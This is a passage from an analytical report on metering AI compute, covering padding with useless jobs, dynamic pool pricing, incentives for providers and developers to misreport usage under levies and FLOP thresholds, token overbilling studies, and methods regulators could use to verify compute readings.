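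Let *p* be the unit price of the real job, *q* the unit price of the useless one, and *s* the real job's share of all the running time on the pool before padding. If the useless job fits into idle slots, it saves money when

*q* < *s* × *p*.

Customer A accounts for half of the running time, so padding is worthwhile for A at any price below $2. For a customer with 1% of the running time, the price would have to be below $0.04. The largest customers therefore have the most to gain from padding, and they are the ones that compute thresholds are meant to catch.

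Padding also works only if a slot is idle. If the pool had only two slots, the useless job would have to wait for A and B to finish, which would double the makespan to 20 hours. Each reading would then be 6.67 units, and A's owner would pay $30.

The provider would have good reason to object. If B's owner also pays $4 a unit, the padding cuts the provider's income from $40 to $28.33, even though its chips do 50% more work. None of the AWS, OpenAI or Anthropic prices described earlier depends on dividing a makespan, so this trick would not work on them.

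An additive meter would charge A $40 for its own 10 hours. The useless job would raise the bill by $5 to $45 and double the reported total from 10 units to 20.

### Comparing the metering rules

Acilan and colleagues describe other ways to split a makespan. An equal split divides the makespan by the number of jobs, regardless of their running times. The Banzhaf rule, from game theory, averages how much a job would lengthen the makespan of each possible group of the other jobs.

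Applied to the three-slot pool, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A's reading, no padding | A's reading, useless 1-hour job | A's reading, useless 10-hour job | Owner's total units, 10-hour job | Owner's bill, before and after the 10-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $40 → $45 |
| Time-proportional | 5 | 4.76 | 3.33 | 6.67 | $20 → $15 |
| Shapley | 5 | 4.83 | 3.33 | 6.67 | $20 → $15 |
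| Equal split | 5 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | $20 → $15 |
| Banzhaf | 5 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 5 | $20 → $11.25 |

The equal split is the easiest to exploit, because a useless one-minute job lowers A's reading as much as a useless 10-hour job.

Under the Banzhaf rule, even the owner's total can fall. Suppose the owner runs two useless 5-hour jobs, one after the other, in the idle slot. A's reading is then 3.125 units and each useless job's is 0.625, for a total of 4.375 instead of 5. The owner would save money even if every unit cost $4. Under the Shapley rule, padding doesn't lower the total in this pool, where jobs compete only for slots, but it can when some jobs need the same scarce resource, as in the earlier blockchain example with a 10% saving.

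The weighted area rule, which fixes its weights in advance, would resist padding here too. But an hour on a popular type of chip would count for more than an hour on an unpopular one, even if both chips performed the same number of operations. A regulator would have to remove the weights before comparing the reading with a FLOP threshold.

A meter can also look additive when it isn't. Suppose a provider charges for the time each inference request takes to complete. In Zhu's illustrative model of batching, each step takes about 20 milliseconds with 83 requests in the batch and 41 with 256. A provider could therefore double its customers' bills by adding 173 useless requests to a batch of 83. The number of tokens the customers receive, and the operations needed to produce them, would stay the same, so a meter that counted either would not have this problem.

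Reservations create another way to pad. If the meter divided the makespan among customers according to the hours they booked but charged only for the hours they used, A's owner could book the idle slot for 10 hours and cancel after a minute. Wadhwa and colleagues find the same weakness in blockchain fees when users don't pay for data they declare but never use. AWS's reservation terms avoid this by charging for the whole booking.

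### Counting by job or by customer

If a legal duty applied to any job above 4 units, the useless job in the three-slot example would lower A from 5 units to 3.33, and the duty would no longer apply. If the regulator instead added up all the customer's jobs, the total would be 6.67 units, so padding would not avoid the duty.

Counting by customer fails if somebody else runs the useless job. In the example, B's reading also falls to 3.33, although B's owner did nothing. A's owner could ask a subsidiary or a friendly company to fill the idle slot, and would then have only 3.33 units counted against it. A rule based on customer totals would have to include affiliates, as California's revenue test does, and could still miss a job that an unrelated company runs as a favour.

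Customer totals also don't fit the EU and California thresholds, which apply to individual models. A customer's total may combine several models with failed experiments and inference, so a company that trained ten small models could have the same total as one that trained a single large model. A regulator could use the total to decide which customers to examine, but not to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold.

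A simpler solution is to bill by the share-based figure and report the additive one. Even without padding, the share-based meter shows 5 units for a job that ran for 10 hours. The time-proportional rule uses each job's running time to produce that reading, so the provider must already have the additive figure. A regulator could ask for it directly or, given the pool's totals, calculate it by multiplying A's 3.33 units by the 30 hours of total running time and dividing by the 10-hour makespan. The result is 10 hours, with or without the padding.

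This kind of padding would be hard to hide on a large pool. Under the time-proportional rule, a padder who wanted to cut a reading by a third would have to add useless work equal to half of everything already running. If 10,000 chips were busy, the padder would need another 5,000 for as long as the training run lasted. A false report could lower the reading by the same amount without any extra chips.

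### When more use brings a benefit

An additive meter deters padding only if customers want a low reading and pay for what they use. If each unit of recorded use earns a benefit worth more than the unit costs, customers gain by running useless work, and even an accurate meter will count that work as use.

An allowance based on past use could make padding profitable. Suppose a pool lets each customer buy some of next year's chip-hours at $1.50 below the normal price, up to half the number it used this year. Each useless chip-hour this year earns a discount worth $0.75. If idle chips cost $0.50 an hour, the customer gains $0.25 for every hour it wastes. The pool could prevent this by basing the allowance on use from before it announced the rule, but those figures would gradually go out of date.

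Utilisation targets have already produced padding. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the slides for a paper Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues presented in 2011, describes a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users added busy-loops, which keep a processor running without producing anything. A machine with real work for 60% of the day would need 4.8 hours of busy-loops to reach 80%.

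In their other example, a cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks, two stages of a common method for processing large amounts of data. Users who found the map quota too low ran map tasks in the slots meant for reduce tasks, which involved no useless work. A compute rule that treated training and inference differently could lead to similar relabelling.

Users can also gain by asking for resources they don't need. Ghodsi and colleagues imagine a cluster with 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users whose tasks each need 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. The memory runs out after 50 tasks, leaving half the processors idle. If one user claims to need 2 processors per task, that user's tasks appear to make fuller use of the cluster, so a scheduler designed to maximise utilisation favours them.

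Their alternative is dominant resource fairness, which equalises each user's largest share of any resource. For example, two users might share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of the second user's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule gives the first user enough for 3 tasks and the second enough for 2, so the first gets two-thirds of the memory and the second gets two-thirds of the processors. If the first user falsely claimed to need 2 processors per task, they would get enough for only 2.25 tasks. The rule removes the gain from exaggerating demand, but it wouldn't stop busy-loops under a separate utilisation target.

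The most recent cases come from offices. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking their token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues were running AI agents just to raise their token counts. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching the counts anyway.

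A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the token use at Meta or Amazon was useless. Some heavy use was probably worthwhile. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

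Employers paid for the tokens, so even a small reward could make wasting them worthwhile for employees. Employers soon changed their policies. Amazon dropped its leaderboard in May 2026. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) described the practice as fading because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. A cap gives workers a reason not to waste tokens, because they may run out.

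Amazon has not abandoned token counts altogether. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an October memo that calls them a "deeply flawed" way to gauge productivity but says that AI adoption figures still correlate well with useful output. The memo encourages managers to compare the heaviest users' output with their usage. A regulator could similarly ask what a developer had produced with the computation it reported.

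Filecoin, a blockchain network for data storage, is a similar case. When it launched in 2020, it rewarded storage providers for committing disk space that held no customer's data, and they could fill that space with arbitrary data. This was by design, because committed space helps secure the ledger. But it made the amount of storage on the network a poor guide to how much customers wanted.

### Paying for computation

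Some blockchains pay directly for computation. Bitcoin rewards miners for solving puzzles whose answers have no use outside the network. A newer approach, proof of useful work, lets the same computation secure a blockchain and serve a customer. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) presents a theoretical model of such a network running AI inference. Pass wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs.

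Anyone with a chip can run pure mining, pure inference, or a combined operation that does both less efficiently. Let *e* be the cost of running a chip for one period, *V* the value of the reward paid out in that period, *S* the total amount of mining, and *p* the price of a chip-period of inference. The profit from each activity is:

- pure mining: *V*/*S* − *e*
- pure inference: *p* − *e*
- combined: *V*/(*mS*) + *p*/*i* − *e*

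The overheads *m* and *i* are the number of combined operations needed to match one operation of pure mining and one of pure inference, respectively. Pass uses 1.3 for both as an illustration. A chip doing both then produces about 77% as much of each as it would if it did only that one, for a total of 1.54 units of output instead of one.

Chip owners enter the market until no activity makes a profit. If the reward is worth less than *i* − 1, or 30%, of what customers spend on inference, it pays for security and leaves the price of inference unchanged. Above that level, it works like a rebate, lowering the price and leading customers to buy more inference. For example, if the reward is worth half of what customers spend, the zero-profit conditions give an inference price of 1.3/1.5, or about 87 cents for every dollar a chip costs to run.

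Pure mining is the nearest thing to padding in this model. A miner with no customer can start from a matrix of zeros and still earn the reward. But at the reward level just described, a chip that only mined would earn about 43 cents for each dollar it cost, because combined operations can accept a smaller reward per unit of mining. The same conditions imply that useless computation returns only when the reward exceeds 1/(*m* − 1) times what customers spend on inference, or about 3.3 times.

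Rewarding computation therefore need not fill a pool with junk, as long as useful work also earns the reward and its output has a buyer. The model assumes that customers will always buy more inference if the price falls. An Amazon engineer trying to climb a leaderboard had no such market, so after running out of useful tasks, the engineer could only use more tokens on pointless ones.

### A base fee on a compute pool

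An additive meter could supply the usage figures for an EIP-1559-style price on a compute pool. Suppose the price starts at $2 per chip-hour and changes every hour by up to 12.5%. If the pool runs at twice its target for 24 hours, the price rises to about $34. On Ethereum, the same 24 steps take just under five minutes.

The time scale matters because the formula relies on some users leaving when the price rises. An Ethereum transaction finishes within its block, so every block starts with a new set of users. Large training runs last months, like the 90-day run the developers of Apertus described. Most of a pool's usage in any hour would therefore come from jobs that were already running the hour before, and their owners could not easily leave. A developer can save a model's progress and pause, but may then lose the chips to someone else.

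Even usage slightly above the target would keep pushing the price up. In a pool of 2,000 chips with a target of 1,000, a single training run that held 1,200 chips regardless of price would raise the price by 2.5% an hour, or 81% a day. After a week, the price would have risen from $2 to about $127, although demand hadn't changed.

For their object-weighted mechanism, Wadhwa and colleagues assume that demand for each item stays fairly stable from one block to the next. A compute pool would meet that assumption, but partly because its users could not easily leave. Their usage would therefore be weak evidence of whether the current price was right.

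A target of half the pool, like the one Ethereum sets for its blocks, would also leave 1,000 chips idle on average, which would cost about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A target of 1,800 chips would leave fewer idle, but the price would then rise by only 1.4% an hour, or 39% a day, while the pool was full.

A large customer could push the price down by waiting. Suppose it needs 1,000 chips for 90 days and nobody else is using the pool. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $4.32 million. If the customer first leaves the pool empty for ten hours, the price falls to $0.53. The price then stays there because 1,000 chips is exactly the target usage, so the run costs $1.14 million. Berger and colleagues' cheapest plan for a blockchain user begins the same way. In practice, the low price would probably attract other customers, and the pool's operator could set a minimum price.

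Padding by the provider is a greater concern. With usage at the target of 1,000 chips, the provider could run useless jobs on another 100 for one hour. This would raise the next price by 1.25%, and the price would stay there if usage returned to the target. Over a 90-day run, customers would pay about $54,000 more, while the provider would pay only for the electricity for 100 chip-hours. Ethereum prevents this by burning the base fee, but a data centre needs the fee revenue to pay for its chips.

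### Slower updates and fixed prices

A pool could change its price less often or by smaller steps. The table shows how far the price could rise if usage stayed at twice the target:

| Largest increase | Price after one day | Price after 90 days | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% an hour | 17 times higher | More than 10¹¹⁰ times higher | 6 hours |
| 12.5% a day | 12.5% higher | About 40,000 times higher | 6 days |
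| 12.5% a week | Unchanged | 4.1 times higher | 6 weeks |
| 0.77% a day | 0.77% higher | Twice as high | 90 days |

Only the two slowest rules produce prices a developer could plausibly plan for. Slow updates also reduce the gain from manipulation. If the price could move at most 0.77% a day, leaving the pool empty for ten days would lower it by only 7.4%. The provider's gain from padding would fall from $540 to about $1.40 per useless chip-hour, though that is probably still more than the electricity costs.

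However, the price would respond slowly to a real shortage. If a rise in demand required the price to double, the slowest rule would take 90 days to double it. Until then, customers would want more chips than the pool could supply, and the pool would have to use queues, favouritism or tips to choose among them. EIP-1559 has the same problem when its base fee is too low, but usually for only a few blocks.

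Alternatively, the pool could fix each job's price when the job starts, much as AWS does with prepaid reservations. This would protect customers from later increases, including those caused by the provider's padding. But if market prices then fall, the customer overpays, and if they rise, the provider misses the increase. AWS would have missed a 38% rise if it had fixed its H200 price before the two increases of 2026.

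Fixed prices would also make the remaining market more volatile. If long jobs held 1,200 of the pool's 2,000 chips at fixed prices, it would make sense to exclude those chips from the pricing formula and set the target at 400, half of the other 800. Demand for an extra 100 chips would then raise the price by 3.1% an hour, and only new customers would pay the increase. If the formula covered the whole pool, the same demand would raise the price by 1.25% an hour.

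The timing trick would become more valuable, because a customer who drove the price down to $0.53 could keep that price for the entire run, even if other customers arrived later. The pool could prevent most of this by setting the run's price at the average for the previous 30 days. If the price had been $2 until the customer left the pool empty for ten hours, the average would be about $1.99.

Finally, customers might start jobs early to secure a low price and leave the chips idle until they needed them. The pool could cancel the fixed price of anyone whose chips were idle, but this would encourage busy-loops for the same reason the search company's utilisation target did.

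## Who reports AI compute use, and what could they gain by misreporting?

Padding requires chips to run useless work, but falsifying a usage record does not. A blockchain rejects such a record because other computers repeat the work. AI compute readings usually come from a single provider, so a regulator has to ask who would gain from a wrong one. Under ordinary billing, the customer has a reason to catch a provider that overstates use, but under a levy or a compute threshold, both may prefer to understate it. The studies of false bills published in 2025 and 2026 all concern overcharging, so they are a poor guide to how often underreporting would happen.

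### Who produces the reading

On Ethereum, a block producer can add fake transactions but can't misstate how much gas they use, because other nodes rerun them. Nobody normally reruns the work behind a cloud bill. The provider's own systems record the use, and Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing it. A customer who reserves whole machines can count them and note the hours, but one who pays for tokens may see only a total. A developer that owns its data centre gets no outside bill, so it reports its own use.

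### Who gains from a false reading

Let *u* be the number of units a customer actually used and *r* the number the provider reports. At a price of *p* per unit, a provider that overstates use gains *p* × (*r* − *u*) and the customer loses exactly the same amount. Together they gain nothing. That changes when a third party, such as a government, collects or pays money on the basis of the reading:

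| What depends on the reading | Combined gain of provider and customer | Who wants what |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's bill | None | Provider gains from a high reading, customer from a low one |
| A levy of *l* per unit, paid to a third party | *l* × (*u* − *r*) | Both gain from a low reading |
| A legal duty that costs *F* to meet above a threshold | *F*, if *u* is above the threshold and *r* below it | Both gain from a reading just below the threshold |
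| A subsidy of *s* per unit | *s* × (*r* − *u*) | Both gain from a high reading |

For a developer with its own data centre, only the combined gain matters, because there is no second company with a different interest.

The levy is the simplest case. Suppose a customer uses 10 million chip-hours at $2 each, and a government charges a levy of $0.20 per chip-hour. With accurate reporting, the bill is $20 million plus a levy of $2 million. If the provider records only 9 million chip-hours and raises the price to about $2.22, it still receives $20 million, but the levy falls to $1.8 million. The two companies can share the $200,000 they save.

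They don't need a secret payment, because the higher price appears on the invoice. The 11% difference would also be hard to spot, since AWS raised one of its reservation prices by 38% during 2026. The arrangement resembles the off-chain agreements that EIP-1559 resists, but on Ethereum the parties to a private deal can't reduce the gas that nodes count.

A threshold creates a different incentive, because a developer gains the same amount however much use it hides, as long as its reported total falls below the threshold. A developer that has used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one model is 5% above the EU threshold. On H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, the excess is about 350,000 chip-hours. If complying with the extra duties would cost $5 million (an invented figure), each hidden chip-hour is worth about $14, or 70 times the levy in the previous example. A developer far above the threshold would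 have to hide much more use to gain the same amount.

The developer can also avoid the duties lawfully by training a little less. If the resulting loss in quality would cost it only $1 million, lying gains it $1 million rather than $5 million. It may not need to lie outright either, because the 30% margin in the EU guidelines leaves room to choose convenient assumptions.

Under a subsidy, the companies would over-report their compute use. At $0.50 per chip-hour, falsely reporting a million extra chip-hours would bring in $500,000. Padding the total by running useless jobs would earn the same subsidy, but the companies would have to supply the chips and electricity. A company worried about inspection might still choose padding, because the jobs would leave genuine logs and power readings.

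### Why the burn has the opposite effect here

Ethereum burns the base fee, which makes fake transactions expensive for the block producer. A compute pool could deter padding by operators in the same way, by sending the base fee to a third party. In the earlier example, where the pool's price was $2 per chip-hour, a provider could run 100 useless chip-hours and collect an extra $54,000 from customers over 90 days. If the whole fee went to a third party, those hours would cost the provider $200 and earn it nothing.

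But the provider and its customer would then save $2 on every real chip-hour they hid. A 90-day run on 1,000 chips takes 2.16 million chip-hours, so hiding a quarter of it would save them $1.08 million. Ethereum's users and block producers also share an interest in hiding gas from the burn, but the verifying nodes prevent them from doing so.

Sending only a small part of the fee to a third party would reduce the temptation to hide use, but it might not stop the padding. Let *γ* be the share of the fee that the provider keeps. In the same example, each useless chip-hour brings in $540 of extra fees, so padding is unprofitable only if

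540 × *γ* ≤ 2 × (1 − *γ*),

ignoring electricity. The provider could keep less than 0.4% of the fee. With the slowest price rule considered earlier, a useless chip-hour brings in only about $1.40. The third party would then need to take 41% of the fee, or $0.82 per chip-hour. This is still four times the $0.20 levy, and the gain from hiding each hour would be four times as large.

### How large a penalty would deter it?

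Companies that care only about money will report honestly if

*q* × *P* ≥ *G*,

where *q* is the probability of detection, *P* the penalty and *G* the joint gain from the false reading. Hiding one million chip-hours at a levy of $0.20 gains $200,000. If the regulator detects 5% of such cases, the penalty has to be at least $4 million, or 20 times the gain. If it detects half of them, $400,000 is enough.

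If the companies also have to repay the levy when the regulator catches them, the extra penalty can be slightly smaller. They keep the gain only when they aren't caught, so the condition becomes *q* × *P* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *G*, which gives a minimum penalty of $3.8 million at a 5% detection rate. In the threshold example, where the gain is $5 million, the first formula gives a minimum penalty of $100 million at the same detection rate.

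The penalty has to match the joint gain because either company can compensate the other. If a law fined the provider only for its own share of a $200,000 saving, the fine would be too lenient, since the customer could offer the provider the rest of the saving. The companies must also be able to pay. A $100 million fine deters a firm with $10 million in assets no more than a $10 million fine does. Heim and colleagues suggest linking compliance to a provider's operating licence or its access to advanced chips, which could cost a large provider far more than a fine. They also suggest a whistleblower scheme, which would raise *q* because a false record of a large training run would probably require several employees at both companies to stay silent.

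### How much could a seller overstate a token bill?

Research on false AI bills has concentrated on token counts, which sellers gain by inflating and buyers often can't check. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

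The researchers also tested how much a seller could overcharge if it had to publish the probability of each token, so that customers could reject an implausible division of the text into tokens. The possible overcharge depended on top-p, a setting that limits the model at each step to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, it was up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The model's randomness was set fairly high, as it might be for creative writing. These results come from the researchers' own experiments and don't show that any company has overcharged customers this way.

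Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport. A dishonest seller could advertise a per-token price 20% below an honest rival's, report 25% more tokens and earn the same per answer while attracting more customers.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that when a bill is the sum of its token prices, each token's price must be the sum of fixed prices for its characters, or the seller will have a reason to misreport how the text was split into tokens. For example, if tokens average four characters, a price of $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs $0.00008 however the seller splits it. The rule doesn't stop a seller from making answers longer, and customers can count characters only in text they can see.

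Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. The customer pays for the reasoning tokens but sees only the answer or a summary. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes a seller that reports too many hidden tokens from one that adds low-effort text to the reasoning. Overreporting is a false reading, while adding text is operator padding if the model really generates the text.

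*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, with hidden reasoning making up more than 60% of the cost. Misreporting the hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer over $12,000. The paper doesn't allege that OpenAI did this. It proposes a tool for customers to estimate the hidden token count from the question and the answer.

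*CoIn* (2025) proposes a third-party auditor instead. The seller would supply numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and the auditor would use them to check how many tokens there were and whether the reasoning was relevant to the answer. In tests, this method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits relying on evidence from the seller can miss overstatements averaging 1,469% in the most permissive setting, which would turn a $100 charge into about $1,569.

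### What have auditors found in real bills?

Evidence from services in use is thinner, and none of it proves deliberate fraud. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways, which resell access to other companies' models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices implied, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. OpenAI's own charges matched its published prices.

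This comparison can't detect a false token count because it multiplies the published price by the number of tokens the gateway reported. One of the eight gateways with no discrepancy reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 for OpenAI's own service on a similar amount of input. The gateway may have returned longer answers, used a different model or miscounted.

An operator could pad its compute use by deliberately making answers longer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, showed in experiments on open models that a seller could make answers more than ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. They also looked for signs of this in 15 third-party services. Their test sends each of 20 questions twice, once with an addition that normally makes the answer longer. If the seller is already stretching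 its answers, the addition lengthens them much less.

Seven of the 15 services showed this pattern. In the experiments, the test raised a false alarm less than 2% of the time on average, so seven false alarms by chance would be very unlikely. But the researchers set up the test on open models, and the 15 services advertised OpenAI models. None of the four services that offered GPT-4o mini failed, while seven of the other 11 did, mostly with newer models. Newer models may respond differently to the test, but that can't be the whole explanation if the services sold what they advertised, because services offering the same model sometimes got different results. Chen and colleagues say the findings are not conclusive evidence of deliberate padding.

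Customers have also disputed bills from the largest AI companies. Vaudit, which audits AI bills, reports in *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026) that it reviewed $34 million of spending and found about $1.7 million in errors, or 5%. Outlook Business, relaying a report by The Information, said the invoices came from 60 companies and most of the problems involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI companies denied systematic errors but had refunded about 80% of the disputed fees.

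The refunds suggest many of the complaints had some basis, although a company may also refund a doubtful charge to keep a customer. Vaudit has an interest in finding errors because it takes 30% of verified recoveries, according to its *You're Tracking Token Usage. Nobody's Verifying the Bill*. Vaudit lists duplicate charges, mismatched prices and failed requests among the usual problems, and all three can happen by accident.

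Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that the risk of losing their reputation may not be enough to stop sellers from cheating. They note that companies in other industries have taken that risk when the gains were large, citing carmakers that falsified emissions data, and that many smaller AI sellers have less reputation to lose. The gateway results fit this, since the pricing discrepancies appeared at resellers and not at OpenAI, but ten gateways are too few to support a general conclusion.

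### Why an invoice can still be good evidence

A regulator mostly needs to know about chip-hours, which are easier to check than hidden tokens. A customer that reserved 4,000 chips will probably notice and complain if it is billed for 5,000, and a provider that billed for only 3,000 would lose a quarter of its revenue from that reservation. Because each company has a reason to correct errors that favour the other, an invoice that both accept is better evidence than a figure from either one alone.

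This supports Heim and colleagues' case for using compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Banks already play a similar role when they identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Providers already hold the billing data, which Heim and colleagues judge very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. A customer could declare a planned training run, and the provider could compare the declaration with the machines the customer rented. If they didn't match, the provider could tell the regulator or, if the law required it, cut off access. One provider usually serves several AI companies, so the regulator would have fewer organisations to deal with.

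Better receipts would strengthen the customer's side of this check. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that buy model calls through a broker. A bill can include one genuine receipt twice and omit another. In the paper's system, the provider signs a record of each accepted call, so the customer can match every charge to a call. In tests on five models, the system ran at 94% to 107% of normal throughput. But signed receipts help most when someone wants to challenge the bill. If a provider and customer both wanted to hide a call from a tax authority, they could agree to omit its receipt.

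### When the regulatory stakes outweigh that check

An invoice is most reliable for the quantities that determine the price. A customer might rent 9 million H100 chip-hours and use 7.4 million of them to train one model, which at 40% of peak speed is about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer could tell the regulator that training took 6.5 million hours and inference took the other 2.5 million, which would lower the model's apparent training compute to about 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. Every figure on the invoice would be correct, and the provider would have no financial reason to object because it charges the same for both kinds of work. Only technical evidence of what the chips were doing could show that the customer's report was false.

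Accurate invoices can also understate a developer's total compute if it divides its training among several providers. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer with enough chips to reach a threshold quickly deserves attention even if it leaves before then. They also suggest that providers share information while protecting customers' privacy.

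How likely the two companies are to misreport the priced quantities depends largely on whether they are independent. Unrelated companies could agree to understate chip-hours, as in the levy example, but each would have to trust the other with a secret that could lead to a large penalty, and no court would enforce the agreement. Most large companies would probably not take that risk to save $200,000 on a $20 million bill. They might if the false reading avoided a duty that would delay a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the provider expected to keep a major customer as a result.

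The risk of collusion is greater when the provider has a stake in the developer's success. Heim and colleagues say that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. Their examples from 2024 include Google, which builds data centres for its own AI products, and the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Many leading AI companies have such ties, so the invoice check is weakest for some of the developers most likely to cross a compute threshold.

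## Can anyone check an AI compute reading?

A regulator can check parts of an AI compute reading, but no available method reliably shows the amount, type and purpose of the computation. Provider records give a rough amount, and chip readings can usually distinguish training from other work. Neither shows whether the work was useful. Secure hardware might eventually be able to verify the amount, but today it signs statements about which software a machine has loaded, not how much work it has done.

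### Why not repeat everything?

Ethereum's nodes check a gas reading by running every transaction again. Repeating the computation in this way would cost too much for the largest AI models. If ten independent checkers each repeated the $140 million training run in the earlier SB 1047 example, they would spend $1.4 billion in total.

Randomness is another obstacle to checking AI training by repeating it. Ethereum's nodes all get the same result when they rerun a transaction, so they can detect a wrong one. Training, however, starts from random numbers, and Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two honest runs of the same procedure end with different, equally valid parameters. A full repeat would show roughly how many operations the declared procedure needs, but not whether the developer had followed it.

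The substitutes reveal different things. In this table, "type" means whether the work was training, inference or unrelated to AI, and "purpose" means what it was for, if anything.

| Method | What it measures | Whom the regulator must trust | Amount | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Chips, hours and network traffic | The cloud provider | Upper limit | Roughly | No |
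| Chip telemetry | Power, memory use and activity each second | Whoever controls the readings | No | Usually | No |
| Re-running a sample | Whether recorded steps give the recorded results | Whoever repeats the steps | Declared work only | Declared work only | Partly |
| Signed hardware readings | At present, the identity of the chip and its software | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Not yet | Not yet | No |
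| Inspections and whistleblowers | Equipment, documents and what employees know | Inspectors and employees | Roughly | Often | Sometimes |

### Provider records

A provider's records of chip-hours give only an upper limit on a customer's computation. According to Erben and colleagues, a more precise estimate based on data traffic within and between chips also gives only an upper limit. The records also give a clue to the type of work, since a customer that held tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough has probably trained a large model.

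A regulator could also compare estimates for the same model based on chip-hours, the number of parameters and electricity use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller differences still matter near a threshold, because estimates of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could both be honest, but only the second is above the EU's limit. The comparison also can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures.

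Records from a separate cloud provider are better evidence, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and EU regulators would need cooperation from other governments to demand records from those. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof of compliance.

They also suggest estimating training computation from a model's test results, since more computation tends to produce a better model. This requires no access to the developer's machines and could help with spot checks. But the relationship changes as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computation.

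### Accounting for every chip-hour

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival governments could check each other's large AI projects. They distinguish confirming that the declared work happened as claimed from confirming that no other work was done. The second task matters more for a compute threshold, because a developer trying to stay below it would leave work out of its declaration.

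One approach is to measure how long all the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server, and see how much of that time the declared work explains:

*hours explained* = *declared operations* / (*peak operations per hour* × *utilisation*).

The assumed utilisation matters as much here as in the earlier estimates for Apertus, the Swiss model. If a regulator assumed 50% utilisation, the declared work would account for only 3.8 million of the 6 million chip-hours. The other 2.2 million would look like hidden work, enough for almost another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the developers' figures imply that utilisation was below 50%.

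A power meter isn't enough to check a compute reading. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. A chip's power use also depends on the bit length of the numbers it works on, how often it fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. During training, chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so they may perform more operations than the model needs.

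Baker and colleagues warn that another form of padding, adding unnecessary instructions to a declared program, could undermine this accounting because the program would seem to need more chip time than it does. They suggest checking the code for calculations whose results are never used, but expect this to be difficult. As with any additive meter, though, such padding would also raise the declared program's total.

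### What telemetry can detect

Telemetry is the stream of readings a chip produces about its own operation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, can show that an Nvidia chip is training a model. The readings include power, temperature and memory use, and reveal nothing directly about the customer's code or data. Training should look different from inference because it needs about three times as much computation per token.

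The June 2026 study used 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, including 421 that the researchers disguised as other work. Another 352 were inference runs, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari used the data to build a classifier, a program that labels each stretch of readings as training or something else. It was 98.2% accurate overall. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training.

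Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training. If the same error rates applied to whole jobs, the provider would get about 10 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust the classifier's sensitivity, so a provider could reduce false alarms by accepting more missed training.

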